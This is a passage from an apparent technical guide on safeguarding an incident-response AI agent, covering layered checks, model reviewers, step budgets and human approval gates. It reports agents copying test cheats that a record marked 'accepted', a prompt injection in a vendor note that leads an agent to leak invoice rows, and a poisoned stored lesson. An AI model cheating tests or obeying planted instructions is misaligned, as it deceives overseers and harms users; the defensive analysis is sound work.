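Reversing an acceptance only partly undid its effect. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had overturned the decision. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before acceptance. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled "accepted".

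Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages can't be applied to operations work.

The experiments are less direct evidence about reviewers than the headline result might suggest, because the agents that copied cheats were doing the work, not checking it. Only one experiment included a model reviewer, which was the same model as the workers but approved just 1 of 172 cheats. A reviewer therefore doesn't always miss the faults of workers that share its model, at least when it only has to spot a clear breach of a written rule. But the idea still spread through the record, and 59 of the 172 workers cheated after seeing the cheat there.

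Vaid did not test whether reading about accepted cheats makes a reviewer more lenient, but the shop should assume that it might. Suppose the agent and a model reviewer both consult records of past incidents, and one entry describes a payments rollback that an engineer mistakenly approved. If the entry is still marked "approved", both may treat it as a precedent. The shop should correct such entries, and give the reviewer the written policy and current measurements instead of the team's history of approvals.

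### What a model reviewer can catch

Model reviewers are still useful for policies that code can't enforce. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) distinguishes strict policies from fuzzy ones. Code can enforce a list of forbidden words, but no list captures hateful speech in general, so a model has to judge it. But relying on a prompt where code could enforce a strict rule is a mistake, which Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement.

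At the shop, code can check that version 87 ran just before version 88, but it can't easily check whether the evidence in the agent's report supports blaming version 88. A model reviewer might detect that payments was waiting for fraud-check and that nobody had looked at fraud-check's own connection count.

Yang's results show how valuable this can be. On 87 harmful actions of types that the rules did not cover, mostly in cloud and software-delivery systems, the rules missed 46. Adding any one of the four model judges cut the number that both layers missed to between 1 and 3, or between 1 and 7 if a referral to a person counts as a miss. The rules made independent mistakes, but independence is worth little when a layer misses about half of the actions it should stop, as the rules did here.

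A model reviewer is therefore most useful alongside rules and measurements, to check what they can't capture. It should work from different evidence where possible. Starting a new conversation may not be enough. In Song's tests, a Claude reviewer that had not seen the original conversation scored only slightly better than one that had, and the difference was not significant.

### Gaps in the published defences

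A team that assembles its layers from published research may protect the same place several times. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorted 116 papers into a grid of seven system parts and four time spans. The parts include the model, its memory, its tools and other agents. The time spans cover attacks that work within a single model call through to those that develop slowly or lie dormant.

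Published defences mostly addressed the attacks that researchers had studied most, which mainly target the model, its memory or its tools and take effect within one session. Seven of the grid's 28 cells had no defence, although at least three of them contained documented attacks. None of the ten security benchmarks that Chu examined tested attacks that develop across sessions. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) also found well-established defences for the model itself but only exploratory work on the risks of agents interacting.

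Chu did the sorting alone and recorded what each defence was said to cover, not how well it worked. Companies may also use unpublished defences. Still, the shop can use the grid to check for a specific gap. Suppose its agent stores lessons from past incidents, and an attacker's text led it to save a false one in March. If that lesson misleads the agent in June, even three filters on June's logs would miss the attack, because those logs contain nothing suspicious.

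### Mapping and testing the whole stack

A team can look for shared failures in four steps.

1. **List the harms.** Each harm needs its own list of layers, because a layer that stops one harm may do nothing about another. The list should include harm from blocking a repair that the shop needs.
2. **Map what each layer depends on.** This includes its model, data, credentials, machines and author. Anything that appears twice is a possible common cause.
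3. **Disable the layers one at a time.** In a test copy of the system, the team switches off one layer, sends the harmful request and checks whether another layer stops it. It should also break each shared dependency, for example by deleting a service from the dependency map, and see how many layers fail.
4. **Test the whole stack on the same cases.** Normally a request stops at the first refusal, so the later layers never see it. For the test, every layer should give a verdict on every case, so that the team can count the cases that all of them miss.

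For two of the shop's harms, the first two steps might produce this map, which includes a model reviewer that the shop is considering:

| Layer | Mistaken rollback of payments | Failover of the database | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account permissions | Allow it | Stop it | Account settings |
| Policy rule | Stops it only if it breaks a limit, such as the age of the release | Stops it | Policy server, dependency map, deployment list |
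| Model reviewer | May stop it | May stop it | Its model, the logs and the agent's report |
| Trial on one copy | Limits the damage and may reveal the mistake | Does not apply | Metrics |

Two solid layers block the failover, the missing permission and the policy rule. If an administrator accidentally grants the permission, the rule still blocks the call unless the same change also loosens the rule. Only the trial dependably guards against the mistaken rollback, because a plausible request can satisfy the rule and get past the reviewer. If the metrics are wrong, the trial fails too. The shop would gain more from a second source of measurements, such as scripted test purchases every minute, than from a second reviewer.

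The team also has to decide before testing whether a request that a layer refers to a person counts as a catch or a miss. Yang found that switching between the two reversed five conclusions. A referral counts as a catch only if the person would stop the action. The shop's engineer approved the mistaken rollback, so referring it to that engineer would count as a miss.

These tests can reveal a large overlap more easily than they can prove a tiny joint miss rate. Yang's 7 joint misses in 560 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 2.6%. To support a claim of 0.1%, the shop would need around 3,000 varied harmful cases without a single joint miss. With 200 cases, though, it could notice that two layers that each miss 20 share 10 misses, when independence would predict 2.

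### The cost of extra layers

A harmful action succeeds only if every layer misses it, but a single false alarm is enough to block a good action. If each of three layers wrongly refuses 5% of good requests, and the false alarms are independent, together they refuse 14.3% of good requests (1 − 0.95³). Each wrong refusal delays a repair the shop needs. Chu notes that most security evaluations report how many attacks a defence stops but not how much legitimate work it blocks, so the shop will have to measure its wrong refusals itself.

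Somebody also has to read the reviewers' findings. In Song's tests, only about three in ten findings from each of Claude and GPT-5.4 matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real defects. Every layer needs maintenance and can break. Knight and Leveson note that even in hardware, redundancy can lower overall reliability by adding components that may fail.

Misplaced confidence is harder to measure. Knight and Leveson describe proposals to accept less reliable programs on the assumption that a vote among several versions would correct their mistakes, including a suggestion to buy software by mail order from hobbyists. A shop could make a similar error by letting its agent fail over the database because a model now reviews every request. The shop would lose a permission limit that no argument could get around and depend instead on a model that can be persuaded.

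Before keeping a new layer, the shop should count what it catches that the existing layers miss. When Yang's rules were tested alone, adding an extra pack for cloud systems cut misses from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses. The pack caught nothing new when added to any three of the judges. A layer like that may still be worth keeping as a backup for when the model judges are unavailable, but the shop should not relax any other limit because of it.

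## Limiting how long an agent works unsupervised

The online shop's safeguards mostly check one request at a time, so they would not stop an agent that makes 60 permitted queries, most of them pursuing a wrong idea, and concludes at 20:20 that the database is at fault while checkouts keep failing. A step budget limits that loss by ending the run or handing it to a person after a set number of steps. To set the budget, the shop needs to know how errors build up over a long run and how often a long run still reaches the right answer.

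### How small errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a mistake in one step doesn't change the odds in the next. The chance of getting two steps right is *p* × *p*, and the chance of getting all *n* steps right is

P(success) = *p*ⁿ.

If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, a 50-step run succeeds about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 95% per step, a 20-step run succeeds about 36% of the time.

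*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to calculate how many steps a task can have before the success rate falls to *s*, which gives *n* = ln *s* / ln *p*. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5% the length rises to 138 steps, and at 99.9% to about 693. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task a model can finish, so a small improvement in an already accurate model lets it complete much longer tasks.

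*Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) multiplies reliabilities in the same way for agents that work in sequence. It also gives a formula for two agents that pass work back and forth, where both have to be right every time. If each is right 95% of the time, one exchange succeeds 90% of the time and five exchanges succeed 60% of the time. The formula is reasonable for two agents that can only add mistakes, but a reviewer's purpose is to find mistakes, and the formula implies that every round of review makes the result worse.

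### Errors that somebody notices

Now suppose the agent catches 80% of its mistakes and retries each of those steps once. With 95% accuracy per step, the chance that a step ends up right is

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988,

and 20 such steps succeed 0.988²⁰ = 79% of the time, compared with 36% without any repair.

Each step still fails 1.2% of the time. Undetected mistakes account for 1 percentage point of that (0.05 × 0.2), and failed retries account for the other 0.2 points. The undetected error rate therefore matters far more to a long run than the raw error rate. Catching 90% of mistakes instead of 80% would raise the run's success rate to 86%.

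The 80% repair rate is an assumption, and too high for some models. *ReflectPO* (2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B, a small model, recovered from errors in long tool-using tasks. Its runs contained an error 79% of the time on one benchmark and 96% on the other, and it repaired only about 19% of the faulty steps. At that rate, the 20-step run would succeed about 44% of the time. Larger models probably repair more.

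Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them answering research questions, to see what happens to the errors that survive. The first error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents repair their errors and succeed. But it suggests that many failing agents would benefit more from using the evidence they already have than from taking extra steps.

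The formula also assumes that every step is equally hard. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors in long puzzles cluster on a few hard steps. A 20-step run has the same 36% chance of success if 19 steps never fail and one succeeds 36% of the time. A shorter run is then no safer unless it leaves out the hard step. At the shop, the hard step is probably interpreting the timeout in the payments log, which the agent has to do every time it investigates this fault.

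A model doesn't necessarily fail just because a task is long. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) completed its million-step task by splitting it into the smallest possible pieces and correcting errors at each one. LEAD warns that when steps are completely isolated, a later step can't go back and repair an earlier mistake. Diagnosis is also harder to split up, because code can't check the conclusion the agent draws at each step.

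### Failed investigations run longer

When Lu and colleagues compared agent designs on 500 faults, the failed runs took more rounds on average than the correct ones. A round is a turn in which the agent made at least one tool call.

| Design and model | Rounds in correct runs | Rounds in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 51.3 | 62.7 |
| AIQ, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 50.0 | 55.1 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 43.1 | 50.7 |
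| ThinkDepth.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.5 | 38.2 |
| TaskWeaver, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 13.2 | 14.5 |

The extra rounds didn't earn partial credit either. Failed runs identified fewer of the affected services and fewer of the links between them.

This supports having a stopping rule, because an agent that has run much longer than usual is more likely to be failing. It doesn't show that a cap would make diagnoses more accurate. Difficult faults probably cause both long runs and wrong answers, and an agent that has found the cause has a reason to stop, while one that hasn't keeps looking. The averages are also close together, so stopping Claude Code after 55 rounds would prevent some correct diagnoses as well as some wrong ones, and they don't show how many of each.

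In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence on stopping early. They recorded complete runs by five models on tasks that included puzzles, searches and software repairs, then replayed each run and asked the model after every turn whether it could still finish. Stopping whenever the model answered "impossible" saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A team therefore has to decide whether the savings are worth the lost successes.

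### How long deployed agents run

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who build agents, conducted between 28 July and 29 October 2025. Of 306 valid responses, 86 described systems in production or pilot use, and 60 of those said how many steps the agent ran before a person intervened. The agent ran at most ten steps in 68% of these 60 systems, and fewer than five in 47%. In interviews, teams said they set such limits because the problem was complex, the model's planning was unpredictable and they needed quick responses.

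With 60 answers, sampling error alone is about 12 percentage points either way. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks, and they advise against treating the figures as fixed rates. The survey shows what teams chose to do in 2025 but doesn't compare the results of short and long runs. A ten-step limit would allow the shop's good run, which made six tool calls. But it would probably have cut short most of the successful investigations by the best designs in the table above, which averaged 30 rounds or more.

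Newer figures come mainly from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026, then declined slightly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

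These users were often at their keyboards. Experienced users let Claude Code run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. When an alert starts the shop's agent, there may be nobody watching, so the shop can't rely on someone interrupting it and has to set the limit beforehand.

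The most ambitious agent runs are becoming much longer. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (November 2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely across many sessions. One reason to allow long runs is that stopping for a person takes a lot of time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person.

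### What to count

A budget can limit several things, and each limit catches a different problem:

| Limit | What it catches | How it can misfire at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Any run that goes on unusually long | It counts a glance at the dependency map the same as a search through a million log lines |
| Time | A run that keeps the engineer waiting, even if one slow tool is the reason | It ends a sound investigation because the log system is slow that evening |
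| Tokens | Runaway cost | One bulky log result uses up most of the allowance |
| Repeated queries | An agent going in circles | It blocks a second look at the error rate, which may have changed |
| No new evidence | An agent that stays busy without learning anything | It treats an empty result as worthless, although silence from fraud-check is a symptom |

Because the prompt grows with every call, token use rises faster than the number of calls. If every result adds 1,000 tokens, 25 calls resend 300,000 tokens of old results, and 50 calls resend 1,225,000. Halving the number of calls cuts the cost of resending old results by about three quarters.

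Limits on calls, time and tokens are easy to enforce, but they are slow to stop an agent that is stuck. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that sent a question to the wrong person, then spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A limit of 100 turns would not have stopped it, since the whole run had only 98. A rule that stopped the agent after eight turns without anything new would have ended the wait 73 turns earlier.

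Repetition is common in diagnosis too. In Lu and colleagues' study, agents using Qwen often followed request records from service to service five times in a row without trying another kind of query, while agents using Sonnet rarely did. Code can detect exact repeats by comparing the tool, its inputs and the time window, so checking the error rate at 20:10 would not count as a repeat of the check at 20:05. This comparison would miss an agent that keeps rewording the same search.

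"No new evidence" is closest to what the shop cares about but hardest to define in code. A rough version could check whether the last eight calls returned data about any service, metric or time window not already in the trace. An agent could pass that test by querying unrelated services, so the check works best alongside a fixed limit.

The shop could also ask the model whether it is making progress, but models were too optimistic in the BAGEN tests. In runs that eventually failed, they usually still predicted success after spending 60% of the budget and recognised the failure only in the last fifth. A model's internal activity may give better warnings. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, used it to predict failure as early as the first round. That method requires access to the model's internals, so the shop could use it only with a model it runs itself.

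An agent should still be able to stop before its limit to ask for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But it warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, so letting the agent stop itself is useful but doesn't replace a limit in code.

### Checking the evidence along the way

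A limit ends a bad investigation without improving it. An evidence checkpoint is a point where the agent has to compare its theory with what it has found before it may continue or report. Lu and colleagues built a version called DiagGuard, which adds two parts to an existing agent without changing the agent's own design:

- The Grounder works before the first query. It gives the agent a profile of the data that actually exist, so that the agent doesn't search for names that are missing or overlook a whole category of measurements.
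- The Verifier works twice. Before the investigation, it gives the agent a list of common mistakes to check for, such as failing to compare with a healthy period. When the agent drafts a conclusion, the Verifier makes it reconcile that conclusion with the evidence it has collected.

In one test, a faulty disk on a storage machine slowed the services that depended on it. Without DiagGuard, the agent blamed an always-noisy advertising service and never examined the storage machines. With DiagGuard, it went on to examine them and found the fault.

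DiagGuard raised accuracy in all 14 combinations of design, model and test system, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. Both extremes come from a set of only 57 cases, so they represent 2 and 20 additional correct diagnoses. The largest gain went to mABC, which had started at 3.5%. A test on 400 incidents, with five runs of each, gives a steadier estimate for one agent, ThinkDepth.ai:

| Version | Accuracy | Rounds | Cost per incident |
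|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 43.5% | 14.1 | $0.09 |
| With the Verifier | 47.6% | 19.2 | $0.17 |
| With the Grounder | 48.0% | 16.3 | $0.10 |
| With both | 52.5% | 18.7 | $0.16 |

The two parts helped about equally, and their gains added up. The Grounder was much cheaper, so a team that can add only one should start with it. The most accurate version also ran about a third longer than the agent alone, so a tight cap might have removed the rounds in which the agent checked its work.

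Both parts work through prompts and tools, so the agent can answer the Verifier's questions badly. For example, it may check the payments log again when prompted and still misread it. With DiagGuard, the share of runs in which the agent gave up on a data source after an error or an empty result fell from 15.1% to 4.7%. But agents still confused caller and callee, as the section on root cause analysis described.

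The errors that Wang and colleagues traced usually began early, so a checkpoint partway through the run might also help, although Lu and colleagues did not test one. At the shop, the checkpoint could come after the fourth call, when fraud-check's log shows requests waiting for a database connection. The agent would have to state its leading theory and what result would count against that theory. If it suspects a database fault, that result would be a healthy database, so the agent should check the database before continuing.

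### What the engineer should receive

When the agent reaches its limit, the software should block further queries but allow one last model call for a report. An agent that stops mid-query leaves the engineer with a long trace and no summary. In tests by Lu and colleagues, every agent ended with such a call, with instructions to reason over the evidence it had and report in a set format.

Suppose somebody had changed fraud-check's connection limit by hand, so that the change appeared on no list, and the agent reached its limit without finding the cause. Its handover might contain the following:

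| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Why the run ended | It reached its limit on tool calls at 20:15 without confirming a cause |
| Findings | Nearly all failures occur at the payment step; payments is waiting for fraud-check, which is waiting for database connections |
| Evidence | Each finding with its query, time window and result |
| Ruled out | A checkout release, since the last one was yesterday; an overloaded database, since its load has fallen |
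| Not tested | Fraud-check's own connection count and limit; the link to the bank |
| Changes made | None |

The "not tested" row is the most useful one here because it points the engineer directly to the connection limit. It also has to stay separate from "ruled out", because an empty result from a misspelled search doesn't rule anything out.

Code should fill in the first and last rows from the trace, because the agent may be wrong about why it stopped or what it changed. But code must not supply its own diagnosis. In 26 of 58 failed runs from one agent system, Wang and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had shut down the lead agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. An engineer who received such an answer couldn't tell that no agent had reached that conclusion.

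While checkout is failing, calling the engineer and providing a good handover is better than restarting the agent. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes software that stops a coding agent when a run seems likely to fail, then passes any useful partial progress to a fresh attempt. But restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues examined. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy.

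### A budget for the shop's agent

The shop can set its limit by running the agent on 100 past alerts whose causes it knows, with only an emergency stop at 100 calls. Suppose the agent finds the cause in 70 cases and fails in 30, and four of the failures go in circles until the emergency stop. Each call takes about 15 seconds. If a limit cuts off a run that would have succeeded, the engineer needs another 20 minutes to find the cause. The shop can then calculate what each limit would have done across all 100 alerts:

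| Limit on tool calls | Correct runs cut off | Failed runs stopped | Agent time avoided | Engineer time added | Net time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 18 | 165 min | 360 min | −195 min |
| 30 | 5 | 11 | 100 min | 100 min | 0 min |
| 40 | 1 | 7 | 70 min | 20 min | 50 min |
| 60 | 0 | 4 | 40 min | 0 min | 40 min |

A limit of 20 stops the most failures but wastes more than three hours, because stopping a run that would have succeeded loses as much time as 80 tool calls take. A limit of 40 does best, but its lead over 60 depends on a single run, so the shop should treat the two as about equal. The 20-minute figure is also cautious, since a good handover would let the engineer start from what the agent had already found.

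Research on early stopping often starts from the share of successful runs a team is willing to lose. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* fixes that share, then tries to catch as many failing runs as possible, and Ruan and colleagues used a target of keeping 90% of successful runs. At the shop, that target would permit the limit of 30, which saves no time. *StopLoss* (2026) instead divides the total cost, including monitoring, by the number of successes that remain. The shop's table is closer to that method and shows why the calculation has to include the value of a success.

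The agent would need about ten minutes to make 40 calls, which is a long time to keep the engineer waiting. The shop can page the engineer after five minutes and let the agent continue. By then 52 of the 70 correct runs have finished, and in the other cases the engineer receives an interim handover. Continuing adds little risk as long as the agent can only read. The full budget would then be:

- a page to the engineer at 20:10, with whatever the agent has found;
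- a stop after 40 tool calls or ten minutes, whichever comes first, with one more model call for the report;
- an evidence check if the agent repeats an identical query three times or makes eight calls without new evidence;
- a token limit set well above the usual use, to catch a fault in the software.

The calculation assumes that the agent isn't told about the limit. If the prompt mentions it, the agent may hurry or skip its checks, and the old traces no longer predict what it will do. The shop should therefore test the budget on alerts it didn't use to set the budget. It also needs new traces whenever it changes the model, because the same ThinkDepth.ai design averaged 45 rounds per case with Qwen and 31 with Sonnet.

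## Deciding which actions need human approval

A generous step budget does little harm while the shop's agent only reads. When the agent is about to change something, the shop can let it proceed or use an approval gate, which holds the action until a person allows it. The shop should decide this for each action and situation, because one setting for the whole agent would suit few of its actions. An engineer who had to approve all 40 queries of an investigation would have little time for anything else that evening, but an agent that never needed approval could roll back payments on a wrong theory.

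### Scales of autonomy

Scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely controlling undersea equipment. At a low level, the machine offers a choice of actions. At a higher level, it acts unless a person vetoes the action, and at the top level it acts alone.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each of these can be automated to a different degree. For example, a hospital could fully automate diagnosis and still leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

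Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five levels by the role that remains for the user. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks, and a consultant gives advice while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential. An observer can only watch and press an emergency off-switch. The shop's engineer has several of these roles in one evening:

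| Function | What happens at the shop | The engineer's role |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The agent uses the four read tools without asking | Observer |
| Analysing it | The agent forms a diagnosis, and the engineer can question it | Consultant |
| Choosing an action | The agent proposes a rollback and waits | Approver |
| Carrying it out | Code runs an approved rollback; only the engineer can fail over the database | Approver or operator |

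A single label would hide these differences. Feng and colleagues let the user of an approver-level agent list the actions that need approval, but they also propose certificates that state one maximum level for an agent in a given environment. Malik's five levels apply separately to each type of incident, which is closer to what the shop needs. The labels can also mislead, because "consultant" means different things on different scales. For Feng and colleagues, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative. On another scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets beside theirs, the AI is the consultant and acts only when a person calls on it.

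Their most useful claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A team can give a strong model little autonomy, or let a weak one do a narrow, harmless job alone. They also point out that an agent that needs one simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none, depending on whether the approver would notice a mistake.

### Where "read freely, ask before writing" fails

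Many teams let an agent read freely but make it ask before it writes. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a default like this, in which the coding agent asks for approval before every file write and command. The rule is easy to enforce because it depends only on the tool, and people don't have to approve reads, which are the most frequent calls. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions more finely, by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Code blocks the forbidden actions, allows the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person.

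Reading data can also do harm. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Two of those seven only read data, one from bank transactions and the other from private messages. Of the 34 people who decided on every action separately, 12 allowed each of these reads, the same number that allowed the assistant to permanently delete an old timesheet. The shop's logs also contain customer data, and code can mask names and addresses before the agent sees them.

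A very broad read can also slow the monitoring system during an incident. Limiting the query's time window prevents this better than requiring approval, because an engineer can't easily tell from a query how long it will run.

The least visible problem is how the agent's reads influence the changes it later asks a human to approve. By the time the engineer sees "roll back payments to version 87", the agent has already chosen which logs to examine and which lines to quote. The engineer approved that mistaken rollback because the agent's explanation made sense.

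*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that a human reviewer could unknowingly approve. A user tells an agent to send an external auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer who sees only the final request has no reason to refuse.

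### When asking is worth the wait

Asking prevents a loss only if the action is wrong and the reviewer notices. The shop should therefore ask when

chance of error × loss × catch rate > cost of waiting.

The catch rate is the share of wrong requests that the reviewer stops. Suppose the engineer takes ten minutes to respond. At about six lost sales a minute, the shop loses 60 sales, or $900 at $15 each, and the interruption takes another $100 of the engineer's time. Waiting therefore costs $1,000. Suppose also that 5% of the agent's requests are wrong and the engineer catches 80% of those.

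- A mistaken restart could cost $200. Asking saves 0.05 × $200 × 0.8 = $8 on average, so the shop should automate it.
- A mistaken database failover could cost $500,000. Asking saves 0.05 × $500,000 × 0.8 = $20,000, so the shop should ask.

With these figures, asking for approval is worth the cost once the possible loss exceeds $25,000. The decision can therefore depend on which losses the estimate includes. A bad rollback of all ten copies of payments would lose 800 checkouts, or $12,000, and asking would save only $480. If the old version might also charge those customers twice, at $100 each to put right, the loss would rise by $80,000 and asking would save $3,680.

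The rule doesn't count the loss when a reviewer refuses a good request. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people turned down between 8% and 14% of legitimate requests, depending on what the screen showed them. If a correct failover would save the shop $20,000 and the engineer wrongly refused one in ten such requests, asking for approval would cost another $1,900 on average (0.95 × 0.1 × $20,000). The failover would still need approval, but an action for which the rule only narrowly favors asking might not.

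The 5% has to come from the agent's track record on that kind of action. The catch rate is harder to establish because few teams test their reviewers.

### How often people catch a bad request

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports or recommends without enough checking. It can affect even an engineer who sees one request a month. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that builds up over a day of answering many requests.

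Research on older kinds of automation gives some reason to keep people involved in choosing actions. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then measured how closely the rankings matched on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better routine performance (0.51) but worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). This negative relationship was stronger (−0.90) in the experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions.

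That last number is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of those experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. Most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same meta-analysis, doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a complex system. The experiments also tested whether people could take over a task, not whether they could spot one bad request.

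Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and a later Anthropic post gives 97%. These figures don't show what share of dangerous requests users caught, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in 100 were dangerous.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own code at stake, so an engineer protecting a live shop would probably do better.

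People did much better in the two smaller studies. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers stopped 45% of the unsafe requests. In Yan's study, the group that had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. The overreach included a harmless phone call to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed.

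This is what each catch rate would mean for the shop, with the same 5% error rate and $1,000 wait:

| Study and condition | Catch rate | Saved by asking about the failover | Smallest loss worth asking about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 80% | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Hossain and colleagues, evidence arranged by consequence | 76% | $19,000 | $26,000 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 60% | $14,900 | $34,000 |
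| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 45% | $11,250 | $44,000 |
| Anthropic, all testers | 13.6% | $3,400 | $147,000 |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more requests | 5% | $1,250 | $400,000 |

The assumed 80% is higher than any rate in these studies. Bad requests were far more common in the two studies with the higher rates, and people may check more carefully when they keep finding problems. The tasks differed too, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from fatigue.

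Asking for approval of the failover is worth the cost in every row, but at a 13.6% catch rate the engineer would still let through $21,600 of the $25,000 expected loss. A low catch rate means that approval gives little protection, not that the action is safe to automate. The shop needs a different limit, such as denying the agent permission to run the action, which it already does for failovers.

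*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a team shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence of growing trust.

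### Getting more from each approval

An automated check can reduce the number of approval requests by handling routine actions and leaving the unusual ones to a person. Anthropic's check is a model that is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

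In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check missed 17%. In those cases, it usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. This adds little if people review as the paid testers did, who stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through.

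Standing rules are another way to reduce requests, but in Yan's study they backfired. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. Requests fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group blocked only 40% of the overreach, 20 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve every action. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which only postponed those decisions, and it approved two thirds of the overreach it was asked about. Yan did not establish why the group blocked less, and assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison was not fully random.

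**Grouped approval.** Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of single requests, so they evidently read plans more critically. Some of the rejected plans must be matters of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors. *PACE-SIMS* (Ievlev, Hare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs a laboratory instrument under an approved plan. A researcher reviews the plan once for its science and once for its safety. During the run, the agent may accept a measurement, correct a setting by a fixed formula, retry once, or stop and call the researcher. A run of 8.1 hours and 35 measurements took less than two hours of the researcher's attention.

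The shop's engineer could likewise approve two steps at once, the trial on one copy of the payments service and the full rollback if the trial succeeds. The approval should name the service and version, and expire if either changes.

Longer jobs need checks along the way. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) timed these checks to minimise the total expected time spent checking, finding errors and redoing work. In their test with 48 people, intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. Their model accounts for time but not damage, so it suits an investigation better than a failover.

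**Evidence before the recommendation.** Hossain and colleagues compared four screens:

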